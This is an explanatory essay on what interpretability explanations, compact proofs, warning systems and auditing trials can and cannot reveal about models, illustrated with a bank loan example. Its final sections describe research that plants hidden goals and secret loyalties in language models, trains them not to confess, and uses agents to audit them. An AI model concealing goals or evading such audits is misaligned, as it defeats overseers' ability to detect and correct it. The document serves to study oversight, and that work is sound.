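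The theorem still allows several ways to learn how a feature affects a model's output. Most scoring methods describe a linear model correctly, and a gradient is reliable for a small enough change. Anyone who can run the model can also change the feature and check the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a model with ten features and an output that can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but bank staff answering one applicant's question about income need to vary only income.

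Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the criticism to counterfactuals. They call an explanation informative if it leaves the recipient with a less complex set of models that might have produced the decision. By this standard, a counterfactual is uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model's output varies smoothly. A recipient who learns that an income of £45,000 would have earned approval still can't be certain what the decision would have been at £46,000.

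An explanation can become informative if the bank discloses more. Suppose the score at an income of £45,000 would be 0.54, and the bank states that the score never changes by more than 0.02 for each £1,000 of income. The applicant can then work out that any income from £43,000 to £47,000 would be enough, other things being equal. Günther and colleagues prove that such limits make counterfactuals informative, and that SHAP becomes informative for shallow decision trees. Neither remedy requires a full account of the model, but the applicant still has to trust the bank's statement, or somebody has to check it.

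If postcode and income are correlated, the bank's model may rely more on postcode and less on income after retraining, without any change in accuracy. A faithful ranking of the features would then have to change too. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once in such conditions. The bank could leave the two features unranked, but then the applicant would not learn which mattered more.

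### Proofs that use an account of the mechanism

These theorems apply to people who see a short summary of a model. A mechanistic account contains far more, and researchers can test how good it is by using it to prove something about the model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Running them on all 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million, proves this without any understanding of how they work. Checking every input is impossible for a model with realistic inputs, so the researchers looked for shorter proofs.

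Their proofs are calculations that always return a number no higher than the model's true accuracy. To shorten them, they first worked out what the models do. A model attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of roughly 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to most. The order of the list hardly matters. Because of how these models combine their inputs, a model that is right on certain simple lists, with at most three different numbers in each, must also be right on the more varied lists that mix them, so the proof has to check only the simple lists. An even shorter proof groups the smaller numbers and assumes the worst about each group.

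| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 99.92% | All of it |
| Check only the simple lists | 95.31% | About 1/4,000,000 |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 70.2% | About 1/67,000,000 |

The models are equally accurate in every row, but shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they depend more heavily on a slightly incomplete account. Some of the most simplified proofs guarantee less than 30% accuracy.

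The guarantee weakens because a proof must allow for the most harmful values that the unexplained parts of a model could take, whereas tests such as causal scrubbing only scramble those parts. Suppose an account omits ten small effects, each of which could move the output by 1 in either direction. If their directions are random, the effects will typically add up to about 3, but without information about the directions, a proof must allow for 10.

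In a real network such errors also pass from one component to the next. Gross and colleagues found that one pattern in the attention calculation was about 620 times stronger than the next strongest, so their account of the calculation was nearly complete by an ordinary measure. But when they simplified each of the components that produce this pattern and assumed the worst about what the simplifications left out, the guarantee they got was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up in a network. If so, an account could prove almost nothing even if it is sound and nearly complete.

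Even a tight bound would give a committee less than it wants. A guarantee of 95.31% doesn't identify the lists in the remaining 4.69%, which could easily include the one rare input that triggers a fault. The task also has an exact definition of a right answer, but nobody has written one for an honest chatbot.

Compact proofs are already useful for comparing explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used them to test a new account of those networks against two earlier ones that its authors considered incomplete. For networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, the new account gave a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier accounts alone gave no useful guarantee. More than half of the networks still fell short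 of the 95% guarantee under the new account, even though they have only one hidden layer.

### Recent proofs about circuits and larger models

Newer work often proves instead that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the whole model on every input in a specified region. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), the region is a set of images and all slightly altered versions of them. A program called a verifier compares the full network with the circuit and tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount. The researchers obtained such proofs for standard image classifiers. Circuits found in the usual way, by testing on samples, could stop matching the model after even tiny alterations to the images.

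A circuit can match the model's output on every input without being the only mechanism at work. Hadad and colleagues give a toy example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six parts. The model outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts are on, which always equals the second input. One part copies the second input, so it is a perfect circuit by itself. But two other parts, one that copies the first input and one that is on when the inputs differ, together form another perfect circuit that shares no parts with the first.

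*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) studies how a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation. A solver, which either proves a statement or returns a counterexample, confirmed that a circuit with three connections chooses correctly on all 1,280 listed prompts. To make this possible, Somani removed some of the model's standard components and replaced attention heads in the circuit with short programs, so the proof covers the rebuilt model, not the original. The solver also found a prompt outside the list on which the circuit fails. For the closely related task of matching brackets, the circuit was exact only if it kept all 144 attention heads. A committee could use this approach if it could choose how developers build a model, but so far only for very narrow behaviours.

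Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify how closely sparse autoencoders and similar tools match a language model when words are replaced with synonyms. They work one layer at a time because verifiers can't yet handle the full model. In GPT-2, the match gets worse in later layers. Training an autoencoder with verification in mind cut the certified error at one layer by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features were certain to remain among the top 20 after a change of wording. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction after 21% of single-synonym replacements.

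Unstable features are a problem for warnings too. In Ladner and Althoff's example, an overseer blocks a request because the active features relate to growing a pathogen. After a minor change of wording, the features relate to workplace culture, and the overseer lets the request through. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different kind of stability. It guarantees that a circuit stays the same when someone makes limited edits to the examples used to find it, though the circuit can still be incomplete.

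Gross and colleagues suggest dealing with unexplained parts by estimating what they typically do instead of assuming the worst. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for simple networks with random weights. The method calculates the average output by tracking statistics such as the mean and spread of the activity at each layer, without running any inputs through the network. It beats sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage grows for rarer events. This could matter for catastrophic failures, because a test of 10,000 cases will usually miss a failure that happens once in a million. However, the results are estimates, not guarantees, and the networks were untrained. The method also needs an exact description of the inputs a model will receive, which nobody has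 for a chatbot.

### When to refer a decision to a person

The theory of warnings is older and requires less of the model. In selective prediction, a model decides the cases in which it is most confident, and a person decides the rest. Referring more cases to a person usually reduces errors among the model's own decisions but takes more staff time.

Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, states where to draw the line. Suppose a wrong loan decision costs the bank £2,000, and it costs £50 for an officer to review a file and decide correctly. If p is the probability that the model is wrong, letting its decision stand costs 2,000p on average. The bank should refer the case when

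2,000p > 50, that is, when p > 2.5%

In general, the threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. The threshold rises to about 2.8% if officers correct only 90% of the errors in the files they open.

The rule is the best mathematical argument for warnings without reasons, because a bank with accurate probabilities can choose which files to open without knowing why any decision might be wrong. But the officer still has to find the error in the file, and a reason might help with that. The probabilities also have to be accurate. If the model assigns a 1% chance of error to a group of cases and 5% of them are wrong, the bank will review none of them when it should have reviewed them all.

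Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a guarantee even when the model's probabilities are poor. The bank takes 999 past cases with known outcomes. It scores how badly the model's prediction fitted each outcome, for example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what happened. It uses the 900th smallest score as its limit. For a new applicant, the bank keeps every outcome ("will repay", "will default") whose score is within the limit. If it keeps both, the prediction doesn't settle the case, and the bank refers the application to an officer.

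The outcomes kept are guaranteed to include the true one at least 90% of the time. When the new case's misfit score is ranked with the 999 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from the same population are exchangeable.

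The guarantee can mislead an overseer in two ways. First, it is an average over all cases, so a bank could achieve 90% by being right about only 45% of a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants and 95% of the rest. Second, fewer than 90% of the unreferred decisions may be right. If the bank refers 30% of cases because both outcomes remain possible, those cases automatically count as correct, since the true outcome must be one of the two. All the failures, up to 10% of the total, are then among the other 70%, where one case in seven could be wrong.

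The assumption is also hard to satisfy for loans, because the 999 cases with known outcomes are all approvals. Applicants who would be refused are a different population, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### How the base rate changes the value of a warning

A hypothetical bank makes 10,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong. Its warning system marks 80% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. A second bank has the same warning system but a better model, which makes only 10 wrong decisions.

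| | 200 wrong decisions | 10 wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions marked | 160 | 8 |
| Right decisions marked | 490 | About 500 |
| Total marked | 650 | About 508 |
| Share of marked decisions that are wrong | 25% | 1.6% |
| Wrong decisions missed | 40 | 2 |

The warning system is equally good at both banks, but an officer at the second bank has to open more than 60 files for every error found. Officers may well stop reading carefully, as hospital staff sometimes do when most alerts are false. For one in four marked decisions at the second bank to be wrong, the system would have to mark only about 0.24% of right decisions by mistake, instead of 5%. Warnings of rare failures therefore need a much lower false alarm rate than warnings of common ones, even when each failure does the same harm.

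Suppose reviewers at the first bank correct 90% of the wrong decisions in the marked files. They correct 144 and leave 16. The system never marked another 40, so 56 errors remain. Perfect explanations in every marked file could remove at most 16 of these. The other 40 are in files that nobody opens, so reducing them requires a better warning or a different kind of check.

A supervisor could also review some unmarked decisions at random. There are 9,350 of them at the first bank, including the 40 missed errors. The chance that 500 random draws include at least one of these is

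1 − (1 − 40/9,350)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 88%

At the second bank, the warnings missed two errors among about 9,490 unmarked decisions, so a random check of 500 files has only a 10% chance of finding at least one. If the supervisor finds no errors in 500 files, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean about 56 errors at the first bank. Random checks are good at showing that a warning system misses a common type of error but poor at finding rare errors.

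### New data and unforeseen failures

Distribution shift most weakens guarantees that rely on past cases. The conformal guarantee no longer holds when new cases come from a different population. Chow's rule stays valid, but the bank may be applying it to probabilities that are no longer accurate. The 80% and 5% rates can also change. For example, when the partner firm sends monthly incomes instead of annual ones, its customers will all look very poor. The model will refuse them with high confidence, so a warning triggered by low confidence won't flag the refusals.

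A proof that a circuit matches the model on every input in a region still holds if some of those inputs become more common, though it doesn't apply to inputs outside the region. A bound on average accuracy may not hold after such a change. Gross and colleagues, for example, assume that all lists of numbers are equally likely, so if users mainly sent the lists on which a model fails, its accuracy could fall below the bound.

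Unforeseen failures are a problem even if the bank tests its warning system thoroughly. Suppose the system catches 80% of known kinds of error, a share q of future errors is of a kind nobody has named, and the system catches a share u of those. Its overall catch rate is

0.8 × (1 − q) + u × q

If half of future errors are of the new kind, the result could be anything from 40% to 90%. Testing on more known errors makes the estimate of 0.8 more precise but does not help estimate q or u. Two warning systems could perform identically on every known failure even if one catches all the new failures and the other catches none.

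Connecting the two kinds of failure requires an additional assumption. For instance, researchers might argue that every harmful output depends on the same internal signal, which a probe can read. To support that claim, they would need at least a partial account of the model's mechanism. Random checks don't require such a claim, because they select files regardless of what might be wrong with them. However, the reviewer must be able to recognise a new kind of error, and failures must be common enough to appear in a sample.

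A proof can also cover causes of failure that nobody has thought of, if someone can define the failure. In the task with four numbers, any answer except the largest number is wrong, so a bound on accuracy covers every error, whatever its cause. A bank would need an equally exact definition of a wrong refusal to get the same protection.

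## How much of a model today's explanations capture

Researchers can prove things about whole models only when the models are very small. For larger models, they run experiments. They disturb the parts that are unimportant according to an explanation and measure how much of the model's behaviour stays the same. These tests can show how much the explanation leaves out, which matters to a committee approving a model and to developers repairing one. They can't show whether the explanation helps anyone, because no human user takes part.

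### How researchers test a circuit

Given the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 continues with "Mary". Researchers call this skill indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced it to a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. A test of such a circuit has four steps:

1. Write many sentences of the same kind and choose a score, such as how strongly the model prefers the right name to the wrong one.
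2. Run the intact model. Suppose it scores 4.0 on average.
3. Replace the activity of every component outside the circuit with values that carry no information about the particular sentence, and run the model again. Suppose it now scores 3.4.
4. Replace the activity inside the circuit as well, to find out what the model scores with nothing to go on. Suppose the answer is 0.4.

The circuit then preserves (3.4 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4), or about 83%, of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their circuit on a similar measure. However, they kept the model's MLP layers running as normal, which process the information at each word separately. Leo Gao notes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that their circuit isn't meant to explain those layers.

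The result also depends on the replacement values. Researchers often use a component's average activity over similar sentences, but that average preserves whatever the sentences have in common. All of them need a name at the end, for instance, so a component outside the circuit can still make the model more likely to produce a name, and researchers then attribute this effect to the circuit. Averaging over the whole range of training text removes most of this effect.

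Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, is stricter because it also tests the explanation's claims about the components inside the circuit. Suppose that, according to the explanation, one head carries only information about which name appears twice. The researchers take that head's activity from another sentence in which John appears twice, such as "After John and Susan argued, John sent a letter to", and insert it into the first run. If the explanation is right, the model should still answer "Mary". If the head also carries the order of the names, the swap will corrupt that information and the score will probably fall. Researchers make such swaps throughout the model at once. In the ordinary test, components inside the circuit keep everything they normally carry, so a circuit can pass even if its discoverers have misunderstood what it does.

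A circuit can preserve 100% of a behaviour on the test examples and still be incomplete. Barez and colleagues list three things it may miss: edge cases, redundant pathways, and variations that depend on context. For example, testing a circuit on sentences with two names gives little evidence of how the model handles three. Redundant pathways are harder to notice because the main pathway works throughout the test and the backup is inactive. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads took over much of the copying. A circuit without these backup heads could have done well in the test, but if developers had relied on it to remove the behaviour, most of the behaviour would have remained.

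### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Finding a circuit for each behaviour by hand is slow, and a single component often takes part in many unrelated behaviours. Sparse autoencoders offer a more general description. At a chosen point in the model, they rewrite the internal activity as a sum of a few active features:

activity = (strength of feature 1 × its pattern) + (strength of feature 2 × its pattern) + … + error

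The reconstruction error is the part of the model's activity that the features fail to reproduce. If the features reproduce 90% of the variation, the size of the error doesn't show whether the missing 10% is just noise or includes the signal the model uses to detect that it is in a test.

A better test is to replace the model's original activity with the reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicts text. Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-4 in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), using an autoencoder with 16 million features. The reconstruction lost enough information that GPT-4 performed only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

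Even a perfect reconstruction would describe only the model's activity at one point, not the computation that produced it. Barez and colleagues warn that an autoencoder may reproduce the activity through a different process from the model's own, and that a feature with a clear, believable label may play no part in what the model does next. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points can also find different features. Explaining 90% of a model's activity with features therefore does not mean that anyone understands 90% of the model.

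### Attribution graphs and models trained to be sparse

Anthropic's attribution graphs describe a computation by connecting features to one another. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues first train a large set of features to imitate the MLP layers. They then draw a graph for one prompt, showing how its words activate features, which activate further features that lead to the output. Where the features don't match the original model, they add an error node that supplies the difference. The graph therefore reproduces the model's output for that prompt exactly, but the error nodes have no labels, and the graph doesn't show what caused them.

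The researchers' completeness score is the share of the influence on the graph's nodes that comes from features and words instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. If features and words supply 8 units of influence and error nodes supply 2, the score is 0.8. Even a graph that scores 1 would leave something out, because the method takes the model's attention patterns as given. The graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the first word.

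In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic said that a graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort to understand. An overseer checking one decision could seldom spend hours for a one-in-four chance of an answer. The graphs are more useful to developers, who can spend days on a fault and test a hypothesis drawn from a graph by changing the features involved.

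Gao describes Anthropic's approach as giving up some rigour to reach the most advanced models. His own team at OpenAI did the reverse with its weight-sparse models, described earlier, whose circuits are far smaller than the 2022 circuit. These circuits also pass a harder test, in which the team replaced everything outside them with averages over the entire range of training text. The test is still weaker than full causal scrubbing.

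Weight-sparse circuits are the nearest thing to a complete explanation of a behaviour in a language model, but OpenAI trained the models for this purpose. Gao suggests that researchers could apply the technique to an existing model by linking a sparse model to it for a narrow range of inputs, or by making only part of a network sparse. He also thinks that good measures of interpretability could lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

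### Three explanations of the same small networks

The group-operation networks mentioned earlier show how an explanation can pass many tests and still be incomplete. The most closely studied version of the task uses the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. The network receives two of them and has to identify the single rearrangement that gives the same result as doing one after the other. There are only 14,400 possible pairs, so researchers can check every input, and trained networks get almost all of them right.

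Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed the first explanation in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement by a matrix (a grid of numbers) so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two rearrangements. In their explanation, the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and picks the candidate whose matrix fits the product. The evidence included correlations between the network's outputs and those the algorithm would give, and experiments in which the proposed circuit accounted for most of the network's performance.

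Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and found no sign of the matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They proposed instead that neurons keep track of positions. A typical neuron assigns a number to each of the two rearrangements and adds the numbers. The sum is zero if and only if the combined rearrangement puts a particular object in a particular place, so a nonzero sum rules that placement out. Five objects and five places give 25 possible placements, and knowing which of them occur is enough to identify any of the 120 results.

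Their evidence was unusually thorough:

- More than 99% of the neurons in 228 networks, some trained on six objects instead of five, fitted the pattern at least partly.
- Removing the neurons that didn't fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on five objects. The other two fell to 99% and 98%.
- Reversing the sign of one of the two numbers reduced accuracy to 0%, because they no longer cancelled. Reversing both left it at 100%.
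- Each neuron normally discards negative sums. When the researchers changed the neurons so that negative sums counted as positive ones, the networks' loss, a measure of error, fell even further. The position account predicts this strange result, but the matrix account doesn't.

Stander and colleagues concluded that they had completely reverse-engineered the networks. But they also wrote that it was incredibly difficult to be confident about such conclusions, even in a setting this simple, and urged researchers to treat every proposed mechanism as a theory until they had tested it thoroughly.

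Wu and colleagues, whose proofs about these networks appear in the previous section, then found structure that both teams had missed. Each earlier account was right about individual neurons but didn't explain precisely how they work together. In the matrix account, the multiplication happened in the step where neurons discard negative sums, but the account didn't explain how that step worked. The position account allowed many sets of numbers, including some that would make a network perform badly, and didn't explain why the network had ended up with a good set.

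In the new account, the network uses a set of points that every rearrangement shuffles among themselves. One such set has five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. A circuit needs at least one neuron for each pair of points, so this set needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. This requirement explains why the first study found that networks learn one type of matrix much more often than another of the same size. The rarer type needs at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons.

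In the proofs, the new account's guarantees were close to 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for the rest. The researchers examined the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the account in specific ways, such as lacking neurons for some pairs of points. They claim to understand only about half of the networks, even though all the networks fit both earlier descriptions of individual neurons.

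Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the position account could not fit, and the results went in the same direction as before. Interventions like these can refute an explanation, but passing them is only weak evidence that it is right, because a different mechanism may react in the same way. By contrast, a good guarantee from one of the proofs is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% may only mean that the proof made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

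The share of a network that an explanation recovers therefore depends on the test. Removing everything outside the position account barely reduces these networks' accuracy, so the account recovers nearly 100% on that test, but it recovers nothing when used as the basis of a proof. A committee that receives a percentage from a developer needs to ask which test produced it.

### AlgZoo

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny models, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand large ones. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and do simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC more or less fully understands one model with 32 parameters, but failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort.

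Under ARC's demanding standard, an explanation must make it possible to estimate a model's accuracy from its parameters, without running the model on examples. ARC judges whether an explanation amounts to full understanding by measuring the surprise that remains, in bits. For example, a number that turns out to be positive when it was equally likely to be negative counts as one bit. Training selects one model from a vast number of possible ones, and that selection can also be measured in bits. An explanation amounts to full understanding if it leaves no more bits of surprise than the selection accounts for.

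The smallest model that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. Checking the signs and rough sizes of its parameters takes 14 bits, four comparisons between quantities derived from them take another 4, and two near-exact equalities take about 22. The total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection that training carried out. ARC used this analysis to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Measuring the rate by running examples would take tens of thousands of runs.

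The method checks each region of possible inputs separately, and the number of regions grows exponentially with a model's depth. For the 432-parameter model, which handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, ARC looked for meaningful features instead. It identified the roles of five of the 16 hidden neurons. One approximately stores the largest positive number so far, and another compares the latest number with the largest of the rest. ARC used this idea to build a larger model by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the original model have dense connections to one another, and ARC couldn't match them to parts of the handmade model. Small inaccuracies in ARC's description also grew as it moved on to more complex neurons.

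Readers who took up the challenge have made progress. One found a formula that fitted the activity of four neurons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.992, but had not worked out how the parameters produce that behaviour or examined ten of the other neurons. A second reader found that disabling almost any neuron badly damages the model's accuracy, so there is no small circuit to isolate, and described how the model's internal state encodes the position of the answer. Another commenter replied that the argument seemed close to giving an estimate of the model's accuracy, but that the reader would have to deduce such patterns from the parameters instead of observing them in runs. The second reader then traced which neurons are active at each step and reduced much of the computation to simple arithmetic.

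When ARC announced a contest later in 2026, it still described accurate estimation for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". The contest starts with untrained networks because the estimation method from the previous section breaks down as networks get deeper, even if they are untrained.

### Results on the newest models

Explanations of commercial models are far from meeting the same standard. ARC's executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that anyone can test GPT-5.6 on a set of maths problems, but nobody can predict its success rate by analysing how it works. The director argues that an explanation must exist in principle, but gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI overtakes its work.

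Other researchers look for a part of a large model that matters more than the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of internal patterns, called the J-space, that Anthropic's Claude can put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these patterns to the small share of human brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning. Once the pattern for France is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

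In their commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache write that the patterns occupy a band of intermediate layers. Anthropic was still revising its report during its exchanges with them, partly in response to their questions.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-space much as others test a circuit, by preventing Claude from using it. The model still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. A relatively small part of the model's activity therefore seems to have a large effect on reasoning, though most of what the model does, including fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts, happens without it. If a deceptive plan requires deliberate reasoning, the J-space would be a sensible place to look for it, but a fault that comes from a wrongly memorised fact or a habit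 of phrasing might never appear there.

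## Trials in which researchers look for known faults

To test whether an incomplete explanation would lead anyone to a fault, researchers plant a fault in a model, give the model to people or tools that don't know what the fault is, and count how often they find it. A committee can't learn this from a circuit's test score. At the bank, researchers could train a copy of the loan model on altered records in which every applicant with a reference number ending in 7 defaulted. The copy would learn to refuse such applicants. Auditors would then examine the copy and an untouched model, and say which one was faulty and why.

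Without the untouched model, an auditor who called every model faulty would get a perfect score. Most of these trials are relevant to approving or repairing a model, though the experiments with probes are also relevant to checking single outputs. The trials measure how often a tool that explains only part of a model still succeeds. The success rate applies to faults like the planted ones, and researchers can plant only faults they have thought of.

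### Planted cues in image models

The early trials used image classifiers and spurious cues, which accompany the right answer in the training data but have no real connection with it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it labelled 97% of empty scenes with the animal that had appeared there in training. The researchers then applied 15 methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, that score each pixel and display the scores as a heat map. The maps emphasised the background.

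The same maps were much less useful for other faults. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training pictures, the map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the map from a network that had learned the right label. They also replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers, starting from the top layer. Several methods still produced almost the same map, so a developer who relied on them might not notice that part of the network no longer worked.

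Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median rating for a model that relied on backgrounds was 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, compared with 3 or 4 for a normal model. Most testers noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended the model. Testers more firmly rejected a model trained on mislabelled data, mainly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on predictions in a task they know nothing about.

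The pictures in that study contained the cue, so the maps could highlight it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues later considered users who don't know which cue to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained models to estimate the age of bones from X-rays of hands, and pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child who had not reached puberty. Other models learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as faulty only if adding the cue to other X-rays made it answer "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

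The researchers compared heat maps on a scale of visual similarity, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. A user who suspects that a model relies on the tag will look at X-rays with tags. The faulty model's maps for these X-rays had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. But the maps of a normal model, which ignores the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a user could easily mistake a normal model for a faulty one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to a user who knew about it.

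A user who doesn't suspect the tag will probably look at ordinary X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty model's maps of these with a normal model's maps, and concluded that they would not alert anyone to the tag. The evidence for this is mixed, because the maps were highly similar for one method (a similarity of 0.75) but differed somewhat for the other three (0.35 to 0.39). Even so, a real user has no normal model for comparison, and a difference between two maps of untagged X-rays doesn't point to a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more favourable view, proposing a way to score all types of explanation on the same scale when the cue is unknown and arguing that some of them may be effective.

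The 2022 study also included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants learned that the model might rely on spurious cues and others didn't. They rated a classifier of dog breeds on the same five-point scale. These are the median ratings for a faulty model, so lower is better:

| Explanation shown | Participants not told about cues | Participants told about cues |
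|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts, such as stripes | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

Explanations made people more cautious about the faulty model, but only those who knew about the cues and saw concept scores rejected it. Some of the caution was indiscriminate, since participants who saw influential training pictures gave a normal model a rating of 3 as well. Users of the concept method have to name a concept first, which may be why it worked best for people who already had a cue to test. A developer who suspects a particular cue can therefore use some explanations to confirm it, but can't count on them to reveal a cue the developer doesn't already suspect.

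### A language model with a hidden goal

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, applied the design to language models. They fine-tuned a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret, then asked teams of researchers who didn't know the goal to find it, an exercise they called an auditing game. Unlike an X-ray model, which can only make a wrong classification, a language model can give misleading answers when an auditor asks what it is trying to do.

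These trials are difficult to run with people. Participants can't repeat an investigation because they know the answer after the first round, their skill varies, and there aren't enough experts to produce reliable statistics. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start the same investigation from the beginning as often as researchers like.

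One agent investigated the model from the hidden-goal game. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one published example, an agent used those tools to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. The agent solved the game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It often fixed on an early idea and stopped looking for others. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

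Repeated attempts are of little use to an auditor who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one right answer about 75% of the time, but they would also produce many wrong ones.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to its agent winning the game. This is good evidence that a partial view of a model's internals can help auditors find a concealed fault, because the agent had nothing close to a complete account of the model. However, Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent, which may have inflated its score. Outside auditors would need the developer to share the model's internals and training data.

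Of two other agents, one received a description of a behaviour, such as flattery, and built a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other agent held hundreds of conversations with a model in search of anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks and models differed, but they fit the pattern from the image studies that it is easier to test for a known fault than to find one that nobody has identified.

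### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Results from a single model may depend on its peculiarities. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, produced 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on example conversations that displayed it and others on invented documents that described it. In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents at first admitted to the behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations in response to about 9%. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, and the more effective of two methods reduced these rates to about 2% and 1% respectively.

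An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it could submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. This scoring is generous for a risk committee's purposes, since the committee would have to investigate all ten guesses. Every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report a fault in a sound model.

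The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. It easily found behaviours that appear in almost every reply, such as flattery. The best additional tool raised the rate to 58.0% without using the model's internals. This tool removed the formatting that marks a text as a chat and had the model continue many varied openings written by another AI system. Models trained to withhold information as assistants sometimes revealed more outside that role.

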